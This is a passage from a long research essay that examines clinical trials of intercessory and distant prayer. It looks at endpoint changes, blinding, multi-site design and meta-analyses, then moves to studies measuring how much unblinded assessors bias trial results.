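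This account conflicts with the published paper on two important points. One is who reviewed the charts. According to the paper, the reviewer was a physician, but Sicher's degree is listed there as an M.A. In both versions, the reviewer could not see the patients' names.

The other question is when the endpoint changed. Sicher and colleagues justified dropping mortality by noting that, between the pilot and the second trial, San Francisco doctors had begun giving patients a three-drug combination that greatly reduced deaths. They wrote that they therefore expected no difference in deaths, used other endpoints "in the study design", and hypothesised from the pilot that treated patients would have fewer and less severe illnesses. Bronson, as Stenger quotes him, thought they had been careful never to say that they had designed the trial around the illnesses. That seems too kind, since their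 wording comes very close to saying so. If Bronson's chronology is right, the paper misdescribed the trial rather than merely leaving something out.

The Skeptic's Dictionary also argues that the authors could not have changed the endpoint in 1996, because the study they cite on the drugs' benefits came out in September 1997. This argument is weak, since authors writing in 1998 would naturally cite the best evidence then in print, even for something they had expected two years earlier.

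Targ died of a brain tumour in July 2002, five months before Bronson's article appeared, so she could not answer it. Her side has to come from the paper and from interviews, such as one she gave Davidson early that year in *Does Prayer Really Work?*. She said there that she followed the data and was "not a true believer". Davidson repeated the explanation that the new drugs had kept the patients alive, but did not say when the team had settled on other outcomes. Writers sympathetic to psychical research have not defended the trial strongly. In the Psi Encyclopedia entry *Elisabeth Targ*, Duggan cited Bronson and accepted that the trial was insufficiently blinded and statistically flawed.

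Bronson's account deserves considerable weight because its main source co-wrote the paper and had little to gain from discrediting it. A protocol that listed the endpoints and was dated before the code was broken would settle the matter.

### How blinded charts can carry an unblinded choice

Bronson himself allowed that "the data may all be legitimate". This can sound odd next to a charge that the trial was not blinded, but the two fit together. Suppose that events went as he described and that the chart reviewer was perfectly honest and recognised nobody:

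1. The statistician breaks the code, and the team sees that the groups do not differ in deaths, symptoms or quality of life.
2. The team keeps looking and finds that the controls spent more days in hospital.
3. Someone proposes counting illnesses. Patients who have been in hospital have usually been ill, so the team can now expect the count to favour the treated group, whether or not anyone thinks of it that way.
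4. An assistant removes the names from the charts and gives them new codes.
5. The reviewer records every illness correctly, with no idea which group any chart belongs to.
6. The statistician puts the charts back into their groups, and the treated patients turn out to have had fewer illnesses.

At step 3, people who knew the results so far chose what to count next. This introduced a bias that removing names at step 4 could not correct. A second reviewer working from the same list would get the same answer, so agreement between reviewers would not reveal the bias.

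The P value also understates the chance of a false positive, because Bronson's sequence includes seven comparisons (deaths, symptoms, quality of life, mood, CD4 counts, hospital stays and doctor visits). If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. They are related, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is still well above 5%.

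The authors have a partial defence. They reported the outcomes that showed no benefit (deaths, symptoms, quality of life and CD4 counts) along with the successes. They also tested all eleven outcomes together by reshuffling the patients 10,000 times, and only 154 of the shuffles separated the groups as strongly as the real assignment had (P = .015). This test accounts for the number of outcomes and the correlations between them, but not for how the outcomes were chosen. If the team added illness counts because the hospital figures looked promising, the eleven include extra measures of a difference they had already seen.

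Observer bias could also have affected the results, depending on who read the charts. A reviewer who had met the patients might have recognised one from an unusual history, even with the name removed. Some of the work also required judgement, such as deciding whether an illness was new or had appeared before the trial. But a biased reviewer could hardly have counted 10 days in hospital as 68, and the patients' own doctors, who decided on admissions, did not know which group each patient was in. A chance difference, made easier to find by the late choice of endpoint, explains the hospital figures better than observer bias does.

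### The larger trial

The 1998 result helped Targ win $1.5 million from the US National Institutes of Health for two more trials, one in AIDS and one in glioblastoma, the brain cancer that later killed her. The AIDS trial appeared four years after her death, with Targ and Moore among its authors. Davidson reports that its first author, John Astin, had reviewed 23 trials of distant healing, found positive effects in 57% of them, and concluded that the subject merited more study.

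Astin, Stone and colleagues (2006), in *The efficacy of distant healing for human immunodeficiency virus*, randomly assigned 156 patients to three groups. For ten weeks, one group received distant healing from professional healers, another received it from nurses with no training or experience in it, and the third received none. Neither the healers nor the nurses had a significant effect on any primary or secondary outcome. A registry entry that appears to describe the same trial, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Distant Healing for HIV/AIDS*, lists blood tests and questionnaires on health, symptoms, quality of life and mood at entry and after six and twelve months.

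With about 52 patients in each group, the trial would have had a better than 90% chance of detecting a difference as large as the 1998 gap in new illnesses, measured relative to the spread between patients. It could easily have missed a much smaller difference.

In the larger trial, by Astin and colleagues, patients who received healing were significantly more likely than controls to guess that they had, although nobody had told them. A leak or chance could explain this, though a believer might conclude that the patients sensed the healing. A leak would normally bias a trial towards a false benefit, but this trial found no benefit. The 1998 trial, which did report a benefit, had passed its own test of whether patients could guess their group.

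## The multi-site blinded trials and the pooled record, 2001 to 2026

Byrd and Harris each studied patients at one hospital. In 2005 and 2006, two teams reported trials at several hospitals, in which the people caring for the patients did not know who was receiving prayer.

### MANTRA II

Mitchell Krucoff, a cardiologist at Duke University, began with a pilot study in which 30 heart patients received distant prayer and 30 had standard care alone. Duke Health's *Use of Prayer or Noetic Therapy may Contribute to Better Outcomes* announced that the patients who received prayer did 50 to 100 percent better in hospital. But Bishop and Stenger (2004) pointed out that the pilot found no significant difference on any of its 18 outcomes. *Follow-Up Study on Prayer Therapy May Help Refute False and Misleading Information* (Bupp, 2005), a press release from a sceptics' commission, reported that one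 patient died in the prayer group and none in the standard-care group.

The full trial, MANTRA II, enrolled 748 patients at nine US centres between 1999 and 2002. All of them were about to have a tube threaded into the heart's arteries, either to examine the arteries or to open a narrowed one. Krucoff, Crater and colleagues (2005), in *Music, imagery, touch, and prayer as adjuncts to interventional cardiac care*, tested two treatments at once by assigning patients to four groups:

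| | Bedside therapy | No bedside therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Prayer | 189 | 182 |
| No prayer | 185 | 192 |

This two-by-two design includes every patient in two comparisons. To test prayer, the researchers compared the 371 patients in the top row with the 377 in the bottom row, and to test the bedside therapy they compared the two columns of 374 patients each.

Buddhist, Muslim, Jewish and Christian congregations prayed for patients from a distance. Patients knew that strangers might pray for them, but neither they nor their carers knew which patients had been assigned to receive prayer. The bedside therapy could not be hidden from the patients who received it. According to Duke Health's *Results of First Multicenter Trial of Intercessory Prayer, Healing Touch* (2005), a practitioner spent 40 minutes with each of them, teaching relaxed breathing, playing music, guiding them to imagine a beautiful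 place, and holding 21 "healing touch" hand positions for 45 seconds each.

The primary endpoint combined serious heart trouble in hospital with death or readmission within six months. Neither treatment significantly affected it. The blinded prayer arm also showed no significant benefit on the secondary endpoints, but patients who had the bedside therapy died at about a third of the rate of those who did not (hazard ratio 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.82, P = .016) and reported less distress before the procedure. PsychiatryOnline's *Heart Patients Benefit Little From Prayer, MIT Therapy* (2005) described the difference in deaths as not significant, which conflicts with the figures in the trial's abstract.

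MANTRA II found no effect in its blinded arm and an apparent effect in its unblinded arm, but the two arms tested different treatments, so comparing them doesn't directly test blinding. The unblinded treatment included 40 minutes of kind attention, which may really calm people. Observer bias also can't explain the difference in deaths. Chance seems a more likely explanation. The team had four endpoints and two treatments, and if those eight comparisons were independent, at least one would have a P value of .016 or lower by chance about 12% of the time.

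The team also changed the prayer treatment partway through. Enrolment fell sharply after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and the researchers added twelve new groups to pray for the original prayer groups, to simulate a higher dose. Duke Health reported that deaths and readmissions were about 30% lower in patients who received this two-tier prayer than in controls, which it called a suggestive trend. Krucoff said that the secondary results could be "taken pretty seriously" in planning future studies. The secondary results are a reasonable source of hypotheses, but so were the pilot's results, which MANTRA II did not confirm.

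*The Lancet*, which published the trial, responded with an editorial, *Mantra II* (2005). In a passage Bupp quotes, the editors asked whether "a battery of subtler qualitative endpoints" would have been more fruitful. Qualitative endpoints might detect benefits that a count of deaths and readmissions misses. But they would also leave more to the assessors' judgement, and testing a battery of them would make a positive result by chance more likely.

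### STEP

Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006), in *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, reported the largest trial of prayer during treatment. Between 1998 and 2000, they enrolled 1,802 patients awaiting heart-bypass surgery at six US hospitals. Another 1,493 eligible patients declined.

Each patient opened a numbered, opaque, sealed envelope while a staff member watched without seeing the contents. Patients in two of the three groups read that they might or might not receive prayer, and only one of those groups received it. Patients in the third group read that they would receive prayer, and they did. Three Christian communities, two Catholic and one Protestant, prayed for 14 days from the night before surgery. They had each patient's first name and last initial, and added to their usual prayers a request for "a quick, healthy recovery and no complications".

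The researchers had asked everyone not to discuss the envelope with staff. The identical messages protected the main comparison even if patients did, because those patients could reveal only that they were unsure which group they were in.

The primary endpoint was any complication within 30 days, as defined in the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' national database, so Benson's team did not have to invent a score as Byrd and Harris's team had. Research nurses at each hospital looked for complications in the medical records, and an auditor from the coordinating centre then checked every patient's data against the record. Neither the nurses nor the auditor knew which group a patient was in. *Study of the therapeutic effects of intercessory prayer (STEP)* (Dusek, Sherwood and colleagues, 2002) described this procedure and the endpoint four years before the results appeared, but after enrolment had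 ended.

| Within 30 days of surgery | Unsure, received prayer (604) | Unsure, no prayer (597) | Certain, received prayer (601) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 52% | 51% | 59% |
| Any cardiac complication | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Any major event | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| Deaths | 16 | 14 | 13 |

Among patients who were unsure whether they were being prayed for, prayer made no detectable difference to complications (P = .67). The team had designed the trial to detect a drop of 10 percentage points. The confidence interval for the observed difference runs from about 4 points fewer complications with prayer to 7 points more, so a large benefit is very unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

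### Patients who knew and assessors who did not

Complications occurred in 59% of the patients who were certain of prayer and 52% of those who received it but were unsure. Both groups got the same prayers, so this comparison tests the effect of telling patients about them. The envelope unmasked the patients, but the nurses and the auditor remained blinded. Observer bias is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, unless many patients told the nurses which message they had received. It is even poorer because the researchers had predicted the opposite, with complications in 50% of patients without prayer, 40% of those who received it but were unsure and 30% of those who knew they received it.

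There is only weak evidence that knowing about the prayers harmed patients, for instance by making them anxious. The P value was .025, exactly at the threshold the team had set to allow for its two main comparisons. Much of the excess came from one complication, an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, which the team had not planned to analyse separately. The excess also seems to have come almost entirely from the first half of the trial. At the interim analysis of 900 patients, 63% of those who were certain of receiving prayer had complications, against 51% of those who received it but were unsure. Subtracting those patients from the final totals leaves rates of 55% and 54% in the second half. Benson and colleagues had no clear explanation for the excess and thought it might be due to chance.

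Among unsure patients, 18% of those who received prayer had a major event, by New York State's definition, against 13% of those who did not (P = .027). This result is awkward for anyone who expects a blinded trial of a useless treatment to find no difference, since it came from blinded nurses using a standard definition, with a full audit. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes major events as similar across the three groups.

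The paper also understates the size of the difference. It gives a relative risk of 1.18, but the correct figure is 18.0% divided by 13.4%, or 1.35. The paper's figure appears to come from dividing 58% by 49%, the proportions of patients with and without a major event who had received prayer.

Benson's team attributed this result to chance as well, and the results in the certain group support that explanation, since those patients received the same prayers and only 14% had a major event. Among all patients who received prayer, 16% had a major event, compared with 13% of those who did not, and a simple test of that difference gives P of about .13. But readers who dismiss the P = .027 against prayer as luck should be equally ready to dismiss the P = .04 that Harris's team reported in its favour.

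The cardiac complications show how much a trial's conclusion can depend on the choice of endpoint. Among unsure patients, they were less common with prayer, 26% against 31%, and the same simple test gives P of about .05. A team free to choose its endpoint afterwards could have used the same accurate records to announce that prayer protects the heart or that it causes major complications. Benson's team had committed in advance to counting any complication.

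### What several hospitals add

Among the unsure patients, the share with at least one complication ranged from 40% to 65% across the six hospitals. This spread is more than twice the effect the trial was designed to detect. The hospital in Florida enrolled only 22 patients, so chance may explain part of the spread, but hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are and how thoroughly their staff record complications.

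These differences did not bias the comparison, because the team randomised patients separately within each hospital. Every hospital contributed nearly equal numbers of patients to each group, so a hospital that recorded more complications did so in all three groups.

Using several hospitals also limits the damage when blinding fails at one. Suppose that nurses at the Tennessee hospital, which enrolled 256 patients (14% of the total), had learned which group each patient was in and shifted the difference between the groups there by 10 percentage points. The overall result would have moved by about 1.4 points. In a single-hospital trial such as Byrd's, it would have moved by the full 10. Adding hospitals does not help with a flaw they all share, such as a bad definition of a complication or a leak at the coordinating centre.

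Complication rates in all three groups were higher than other researchers had reported for bypass surgery, which Benson and colleagues attributed to their audit of every record. If they are right, ordinary chart reviews miss some complications. An assessor who knows which group each patient is in can then bias a result without writing anything false, by searching some charts harder than others.

### Were these fair tests of prayer?

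In STEP, between 95% and 97% of patients in each group expected friends, relatives or members of their congregation to pray for them. In MANTRA II, 89% of patients knew of someone praying for them. The controls may already have had as much prayer as could help them.

Benson's team agreed that this could have hidden an effect, but replied that asking families to stop would have been unethical and impractical.

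Another objection is that the intercessors could not pray as they usually did. They told the researchers that they normally knew a patient's age, sex and progress, spoke to the patient or family, and used their own words for as long as seemed right. In the trial they received a faxed list of names and a standard phrase. Benson's team said they had standardised the prayers to control when prayer started and stopped, check that it had happened, and discourage intercessors from praying for everyone in the trial. The team accepted that these restrictions might explain the lack of benefit.

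Both objections are fair if the question is whether prayer ever helps, but they are less useful for defending the earlier positive results. Harris's intercessors also had only first names, and many of his patients presumably had praying relatives. If background prayer hid any effect in STEP, it should have done the same in Harris's Kansas City trial.

A null result is also too easy to excuse. Andrade and Radhakrishnan list factors that might matter, including the number of prayers, their length and fervency, the faith and moral character of the people praying, and the worthiness of the patient. Researchers cannot test every combination, so someone can always suggest that the trial used the wrong one.

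### Benefits on outcomes that nobody had to judge

Two trials published in 2001 contradict the idea that prayer appeared to work only where assessors had room for judgement. Byrd's severity score and the illness counts in the 1998 AIDS trial might suggest that idea.

Cha, Wirth and Lobo (2001), in *Does Prayer Influence the Success of in Vitro Fertilization–Embryo Transfer?*, studied women having IVF at a hospital in Seoul. Prayer groups in the United States, Canada and Australia received the women's photographs. Neither the women nor the staff treating them knew that the trial existed. The endpoint was pregnancy, defined as a fetal heartbeat on ultrasound. In the prayer group, 44 of 88 women became pregnant (50%), compared with 21 of 81 controls (26%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 770 trials.

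Columbia University's *Prayer May Influence In Vitro Fertilization Success* (2001) described the study as carefully designed to eliminate bias. As described, the design seems to support that claim, because an assessor who does not know that a trial is taking place cannot favour one of its groups, and detecting a heartbeat requires little interpretation.

Dropouts do not explain the result either. The researchers randomised 199 women, 30 of whom never had embryos transferred. If all 30 are counted as not pregnant, the pregnancy rates are still 44% and 21%.

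However, the groups may not have been alike. Women under 30 made up 22% of the prayer group and 7% of the controls, although the team said it had balanced the groups by age. Chance would produce an imbalance that large about once in 100 trials. The age imbalance cannot explain the whole result, because the gap in pregnancy rates was just as wide among women in their thirties (51% against 23%). More of the prayer group's embryos had also reached the eight-cell stage. A believer could credit this to the prayers, but the prayer group may simply have had better embryos to begin with.

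The more serious doubts are about the trial's integrity. Daniel Wirth, a lawyer with a background in paranormal studies, knew most of the intercessors. In 2004 he pleaded guilty to fraud unrelated to the trial. According to The Scientist's *IVF-prayer study raises doubts*, the charges included using false identities and defrauding a cable company of more than $1 million. The Hospitalist's *Controversy Continues Over Prayer, IVF Study* reports that he was sentenced to five years in prison. Rogerio Lobo, whom Columbia had presented as the senior author, took his name off the paper, and the university then said he had provided only "stylistic guidance and editorial review". The journal did not retract the paper.

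Kwang Cha defended the trial, saying it was completely blinded and Wirth could not have influenced the outcome. But he admitted he had known nothing about the make-up or conduct of the prayer groups, which some critics suspected had never existed. Bruce Flamm, an obstetrician and longtime critic of the trial, replied that Wirth's conviction cast doubt on the data.

If nobody prayed, the result is even harder to explain, because two untreated groups of women had very different pregnancy rates. To create the difference by fraud, someone would have had to alter the assignment list or the pregnancy data. According to the paper, independent statisticians handled both, and nobody has shown tampering. Wirth's record is still a good reason not to rely on the trial unless someone else repeats it.

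The other counterexample involves no suspicion of fraud. In July 2000 the physician Leonard Leibovici randomly divided the records of all 3,393 adults found to have bloodstream infections at an Israeli hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and someone said a short prayer for one group. The patients had gone home or died years earlier. In *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes*, Leibovici (2001) reported no significant difference in deaths (28.1% with prayer, 30.2% without), but significantly shorter hospital stays (P = .01) and fevers (P = .04) in the prayer group.

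No trial could have better blinding. The doctors who discharged these patients and the nurses who took their temperatures could not have favoured either group, because Leibovici had not yet divided the patients. Some records may well have been wrong, but any errors predated the division and could favour one group only by chance.

The differences were also small. In *Effect of retroactive intercessory prayer*, a set of letters about the trial, Thornett, Hettiaratchy and Hemsley (2002) pointed out that the typical patient in each group had much the same hospital stay and the same length of fever. A few extremely long stays among the controls seem to have produced the most significant result. Length of stay and length of fever are also related, so the two findings are not independent.

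Leibovici replied that he had meant to ask whether readers would believe a trial that looked sound but tested something impossible. He called it a "non-study" but confirmed that he had carried it out and had randomised only once. Andrade and Radhakrishnan suggest repeating the randomisation, which would be easy because the outcomes are already recorded. If the P values are right, only about 1 in 100 new divisions would produce so large a gap in length of stay in either direction. The two also note that the person praying had only a list of first names, many of which must have belonged to controls too.

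The table sets these two trials beside the others.

| Trial | Patients | Outcome and how much judgement it needed | Were the people recording it blinded? | Result for prayer or healing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd, 1988 | 393 | New severity score (much) | Disputed | Benefit |
| Sicher and colleagues, 1998 | 40 | New illnesses (some); days in hospital (little) | Disputed for illnesses; treating doctors blinded | Benefit on both |
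| Harris and colleagues, 1999 | 990 | New score based on listed events (some) | Yes, but record numbers separated the groups | Small benefit |
| Aviles and colleagues, 2001 | 799 | Death, cardiac arrest, readmission, emergency visit or heart procedure (little) | Yes, by Andrade and Radhakrishnan's classification | No significant effect |
| Cha and colleagues, 2001 | 169 | Pregnancy on ultrasound (very little) | Yes, staff did not know of the trial | Large benefit; integrity in doubt |
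| Leibovici, 2001 | 3,393 | Length of stay and fever (little); death (none) | Yes, the records came first | Small benefit on stay and fever; none on death |
| Krucoff and colleagues, 2005 | 748 | Heart events, readmission or death (little) | Yes, for prayer | No significant effect |
| Astin and colleagues, 2006 | 156 | Blood tests (very little); questionnaires (much) | Patients blinded, though some guessed correctly | No significant effect |
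| Benson and colleagues, 2006 | 1,802 | Any complication, by standard definitions (some) | Yes, with a full audit | No effect |

It is therefore false that benefits appeared only on subjective outcomes or that only unblinded assessors reported them. However, neither MANTRA II nor STEP, the only trials known to have used several hospitals, found a benefit from prayer on its primary endpoint. These are only two trials, and they also had more patients than most of the others and used endpoints that their teams had not invented. We therefore cannot use the table to separate the effect of blinding from the effects of these other improvements.

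### Pooling the trials

Combining trials can reduce the role of chance, but the result depends on which trials are included. Masters and Spielmans (2007), in *Prayer and Health*, concluded from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate trials, that distant prayer had no discernible effect. A year earlier, they and a colleague had pooled fourteen trials and found an average benefit of 0.10 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. When they removed one controversial trial, probably the one in Seoul, the average fell to 0.012. They recommended spending no more money on this research.

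Cochrane's *Intercessory prayer for the alleviation of ill health* (2009) covered ten trials with 7,646 patients. The relative risks below compare patients who received prayer with those who did not, so a figure below 1 favours prayer.

| Outcome | Trials | Patients | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 6 | 6,784 | 0.77 (0.51 to 1.16) |
| Intermediate or bad clinical state | 5 | 2,705 | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
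| Readmission to coronary care | 4 | 2,644 | 1.00 (0.77 to 1.30) |
| Return to hospital | 2 | 1,155 | 0.93 (0.71 to 1.22) |

None of these results is statistically significant. The largest apparent benefit is for death, the outcome least open to observer bias, while "clinical state", which requires more judgement, shows almost no benefit. Results for death also varied between trials far more than chance would predict, and the reviewers estimated that 83% of this variation reflected real differences.

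An earlier version of the review had reported a significant reduction in deaths. Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Divine intervention?*, traced this to Leibovici's trial, which carried 75% of the weight. The reviewers had used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every trial measures the same true effect and so gives large trials most of the weight. A random-effects model, which lets the true effect vary between trials and weights them more evenly, is the better choice when results differ this much. With that model, the reduction in deaths was no longer significant. The reviewers had also not told readers that Leibovici's patients were randomised years after their outcomes had occurred.

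The 2009 revision used the random-effects model for deaths. It still covered ten trials and 7,646 patients, so it apparently still included Leibovici's trial. His 3,393 patients would be half of those in the analysis of deaths.

Jørgensen and colleagues also objected to the reviewers' suggestion that death might be a good outcome because "A caring God may not wish to prolong suffering". If survival and death can both count as answers to prayer, no endpoint can test whether prayer works. The 2009 reviewers called the evidence equivocal, made no recommendation for or against prayer, and said they would rather see money for any further trial spent on other health care questions.

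### Prayer in the same room

Researchers have continued to study in-person prayer, where blinding the patient is much harder. In 2026 a team led by Katherine Jacobson reported a trial of 180 patients with significant pain or anxiety at a family medicine practice in Maryland. After a medical appointment, each patient received five minutes of either soft music or Christian prayer from a trained volunteer, who also laid hands on the patient. The University of Maryland School of Medicine's *Five Minutes of Prayer Reduces Pain and Anxiety in Primary Care Patients* (2026) reports that pain fell significantly more in the prayer group immediately afterwards and at two weeks, but not at six weeks. Anxiety fell significantly more in the prayer group at all three times.

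Patients rated their own pain from 0 to 10 and their anxiety on a questionnaire. They were therefore the outcome assessors, and they knew which treatment they had received. Adding a blinded nurse would not solve this, because the nurse could only write down what the patient reported.

A lower pain score after prayer could have several causes, and the trial could not separate them. The prayer itself may have helped, or the touch and company of a friendly volunteer may have. Patients who expected prayer to work may have felt less pain as a result. Others may have felt the same pain but given a lower number out of politeness or faith. All but the last would be real relief, and the cause may not matter much to a doctor.

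The effect on anxiety at six weeks is some evidence that patients weren't just being polite, since by then they had less reason to please a volunteer they had met for five minutes. It is weaker evidence that their expectations didn't produce the effect. HealthDay's *Prayer at primary care appointments tied to reductions in pain, anxiety* (2026) notes that most of the participants were Christian, so many probably expected more from prayer than from soft music. Joshua Brown, one of the researchers, said that the prayer worked regardless of a patient's faith, but a mostly Christian sample is a weak test of that. Brown co-founded and directs the institute that funded the trial.

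Jacobson's team acknowledges that it could not rule out placebo effects or the effects of human presence and touch. Touch is a plausible explanation, since patients in MANTRA II reported less distress after bedside therapy that included music and touch but no prayer. The team proposes that future trials give the control group personal contact and touch without prayer. This would control for contact and touch, but patients rating their pain would still know whether anyone had prayed with them.

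## Measurements of observer bias in medical trials, 1994 to 2025

The prayer trials with the most careful blinding also tended to have more patients and better endpoints, so comparing the trials cannot show how much difference an unblinded assessor makes. Researchers in other parts of medicine have measured the difference more directly. They had two assessors score the same patients, and only one assessor knew who had received which treatment.

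This design rules out most rival explanations. Both assessors examine the same patients, so a real treatment benefit, or sicker patients in one group, would be visible to both. A systematic gap between their scores must therefore come from the assessors, and if they are equally skilled and use the same method, it must come from one of them knowing which treatment each patient received.

### Two neurologists for each patient

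*The impact of blinding on the results* (1994), by Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, describes an often-cited example, a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis. One group of patients received the steroid prednisone and intravenous cyclophosphamide, which suppresses the immune system. A second group took cyclophosphamide by mouth with prednisone and had weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine removes the liquid part of the blood and replaces it. The third group had sham plasma exchange and dummy medicines. At every assessment, one blinded and one unblinded neurologist examined each patient.

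The unblinded neurologists' scores showed a benefit from plasma exchange at 6, 12 and 24 months, but neither treatment was better than placebo when blinded neurologists did the scoring. If only unblinded neurologists had scored the patients, the trial would have reported that plasma exchange worked.

Noseworthy's team also tested whether patients' beliefs about their treatment had affected their outcomes. In the plasma exchange and placebo groups, patients who guessed their treatment correctly did no better or worse than those who did not.

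One trial is weak evidence about trials in general, and this one may be famous because its result was striking. The unblinded neurologists saw a benefit from only one of the two treatments, and not consistently over time. Perhaps they expected more from the elaborate procedure than from the drugs alone, but there is no way to confirm that from the scores.

### Pooling the double assessments

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, looked for every trial that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They found 25, but only six had published both sets of results in usable form. They then wrote to researchers and searched the US drug regulator's website, and obtained data from 21 trials with 4,391 patients.

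The team also guarded against its own observer bias by blanking out any comparison of blinded and unblinded scores in the copies used by the colleagues who rated each trial's weaknesses.

For each trial they calculated two odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients who failed divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treatment group divided by the odds in the control group. A value below 1 means the treatment appears to help. They then divided one odds ratio by the other:

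ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

The pooled ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Using relative risks, the exaggeration was 22%. Unblinded assessors were more optimistic than blinded ones in 15 of the 21 trials. The ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so the average is a poor guide to the bias in any one trial.

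The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups. They were lenient with both groups, but their extra leniency towards treated patients created most of the bias.

Blinded and unblinded assessors nevertheless agreed in a median of 78% of assessments across the 12 trials with such data. Most disagreements do not bias a trial's result, because a patient marked too generously can offset another marked too severely, and only an imbalance between the groups matters. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would mean reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients assessed in each trial (interquartile range 1% to 7%).

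### How a few patients change a result

Suppose a useless treatment is tested on 100 patients, with another 100 as controls, and half of each group fails to recover. An unblinded assessor misclassifies six of the 200 patients, or 3%. If all six errors favour the treatment and are split evenly between the groups, the assessor records three treated patients who failed to recover as recovered, and three controls who recovered as failures.

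| Patients misclassified | Failures, treatment | Failures, control | Odds ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 of 200 (3%) | 47 | 53 | 0.79 | .40 |
| 14 of 200 (7%) | 43 | 57 | 0.57 | .05 |

The odds ratio in the middle row is (47 ÷ 53) ÷ (53 ÷ 47), or 0.79. The blinded odds ratio is exactly 1, so 0.79 is also the ratio of odds ratios. The result is almost the same if the assessor makes all six errors in the treatment group, which gives 44 failures against 50 and a ratio of 0.79.

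The same number of errors biases the result more when failures are rarer. If only 10 patients in each group had truly failed, six errors would produce 7 recorded failures against 13, and a ratio of 0.50. This is one reason a median misclassification rate of 3% is compatible with a pooled ratio as low as 0.64.

A larger trial makes bias easier to mistake for a real effect, because it reduces random error but leaves the bias the same size. In the small trial, 3% misclassification produces a difference that would probably be attributed to chance. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same 3%, the count is 470 failures against 530, and P falls to about .007.

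### Would this be enough to explain Byrd's result?

Accounts differ on whether anyone who knew which group each patient was in handled Byrd's data. Based on the percentages in *Intercessory Prayer and ICU Outcome*, about 163 of the 192 patients in the prayer group and 147 of the 201 controls had good stays. The table compares good stays with all others and shows how the comparison would change if an assessor had misgraded a few patients in each group, always in favour of prayer.

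| Patients regraded in each group | Good, prayer | Good, control | Odds ratio for a stay not graded good | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 163 (85%) | 147 (73%) | 0.48 | .004 |
| Three | 160 (83%) | 150 (75%) | 0.59 | .03 |
| Four | 159 (83%) | 151 (75%) | 0.63 | .06 |

Regrading four patients in each group, 2% of the total, removes the statistical significance. The published percentages are rounded, so the true count in either group could differ by one patient, in which case removing the significance would take five instead of four.

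Byrd's published P value came from a test of all three grades, and that result is slightly harder to make non-significant by regrading patients. If the four patients in each group move between good and intermediate, P rises to about .13. If they move between good and bad, P rises only to about .04, and a fifth patient in each group must move to bring it just above .05.

Moving the odds ratio from 0.63 to 0.48 takes a bias with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.77, which is milder than the average of 0.64 in the 2012 review. Removing the whole difference, rather than just its significance, would take about 23 misgraded patients, or 6% of the total, which is within the usual range but near the top.

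An ordinary amount of observer bias would have been enough to produce the reported result if the person grading the hospital stays knew which group each patient was in. These measurements are not evidence that anyone misgraded a patient.

### Rating scales

Severity scores leave assessors even more room for judgement, because the difference between neighbouring points on a scale is often small and vague. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients and outcomes such as the severity of angina, Parkinson's disease, panic disorder or facial wrinkles. Unblinded assessors' estimates were 0.23 standard deviations more favourable to the treatment than those of blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40).

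Unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68%. The average effect must have been about 0.34 standard deviations for blinded assessors and about 0.57 for unblinded ones. The confidence interval is very wide, from 14% to 230%, so the 68% is not a precise correction to apply elsewhere.

The most extreme trial in the 2012 review compared two fillers for facial wrinkles. The treating investigators, who knew which filler each patient had received, examined the patients in person and put the new filler ahead by 1.57 standard deviations. Three blinded investigators, who looked at photographs, put it ahead by 0.47. Some of that gap may be due to the difference between examining patients in person and looking at photographs. Every trial in the review had at least one possible confounder of this kind, such as a delay between the two assessments or a nurse doing one and a doctor the other. The reviewers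 found no clear sign that these had changed the results.

The average bias on rating scales is larger than the benefit that Harris's team reported in Kansas City, which their P value and group sizes imply was about 0.13 standard deviations on the weighted score. An unblinded reviewer with typical bias could have produced all of it. Harris's reviewers were supposed to be blinded. The comparison doesn't answer Smith and Fisher's question about the visible record numbers, but it makes that question more important.

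### When assessors favour the old treatment

*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014), by the same group, reports less clear evidence of bias in trials that measure the time until an event. These trials use hazard ratios, which show how quickly events occur in one group relative to the other. Across 11 trials with 1,969 patients, the ratio of unblinded to blinded hazard ratios was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.12, which includes the value for no bias, 1.

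But this average combined trials in which the bias seemed to run in opposite directions. In the seven trials that compared a new treatment with a standard control, such as a placebo or an established treatment, the ratio was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93), an exaggeration of 27%. The other four compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug for an eye infection caused by cytomegalovirus. In these the ratio was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), so the unblinded assessors favoured the established intravenous treatment.

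A doctor might well expect a drug to work better when given through a vein, so this pattern makes sense if assessors tend to find what they expect. But the 27% figure depends on separating the two kinds of trial. If the reviewers decided to separate them after seeing the results, that decision deserves the same caution as any other late choice of analysis.

The eye studies suggest that unblinded assessors could also hide a benefit in prayer trials. A sceptical doctor who knew which patients had been assigned intercessors might grade their unclear recoveries harshly. Supporters and critics of prayer research therefore have equal reason to want blinded assessors.

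### MetaBLIND

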